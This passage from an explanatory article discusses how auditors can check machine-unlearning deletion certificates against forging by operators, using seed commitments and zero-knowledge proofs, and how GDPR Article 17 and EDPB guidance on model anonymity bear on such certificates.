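The recomputed step then matches exactly. If the record's effect is small compared with the noise, the invented draws also look Gaussian, for the same reason that the step is private. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also raises this possible conflict between privacy and resistance to forging, and proves that few data points can replace another in a single step.

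To prevent this, the operator can commit to the dataset, the code and the noise seed before the run by giving the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each. The auditor should contribute part of the seed so that the operator cannot try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The auditor then reruns some or all of the steps. Both sides must keep the seed secret and should destroy it after the audit.

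If the auditor is not allowed to see the data, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this idea to deletion and includes defences against two known forging methods. But a proof about a run cannot rule out that the operator kept the old model on another server.

### What the law asks

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay in certain cases, such as when they withdraw their consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data. The right has exceptions, for example for legal claims. The article does not mention trained models, so whether the duty to erase extends to a model depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data.

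The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, addressed that question in December 2024. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, it states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and tells regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training data, directly or through queries, is "insignificant". Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and may expect more testing for a public model than for an internal one.

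The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". It lists differential privacy among the techniques regulators should consider, along with code reviews and theoretical analyses of the chosen measures, but says no item on the list is conclusive. It also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

A deletion certificate fits some of this well. It covers every possible attack, and it gives a bound for each record, which suits a standard that must hold for every person better than an average would. But the opinion is about whether a whole model is anonymous, and a deletion certificate gives no guarantee for the people whose records remain. It also doesn't limit what the reference model reveals, which may include facts about the deleted person that the model learned from other people's data.

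More recent guidance has not settled the matter. In July 2026 the EDPB opened a consultation on its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which ran until 30 October. Chatzitheodorou writes in *It's all 'relative'* that the draft treats the same data as anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. If regulators apply this to models, an operator who keeps the old checkpoints may be in a weaker position than a customer who has only the new model.

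Jameson reports in *Mind the gap* that on 8 October 2026 the UK's Information Commission published expectations for developers of generative AI, which cover people's rights over their data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has a section on the right to object but none on erasure.

No authority appears to have accepted a statistical certificate as proof of erasure under Article 17, or to have specified acceptable values for ε, δ or μ. An operator can submit one as evidence, together with the code review and audit results, but should be prepared to retrain the model if the regulator does not accept it.
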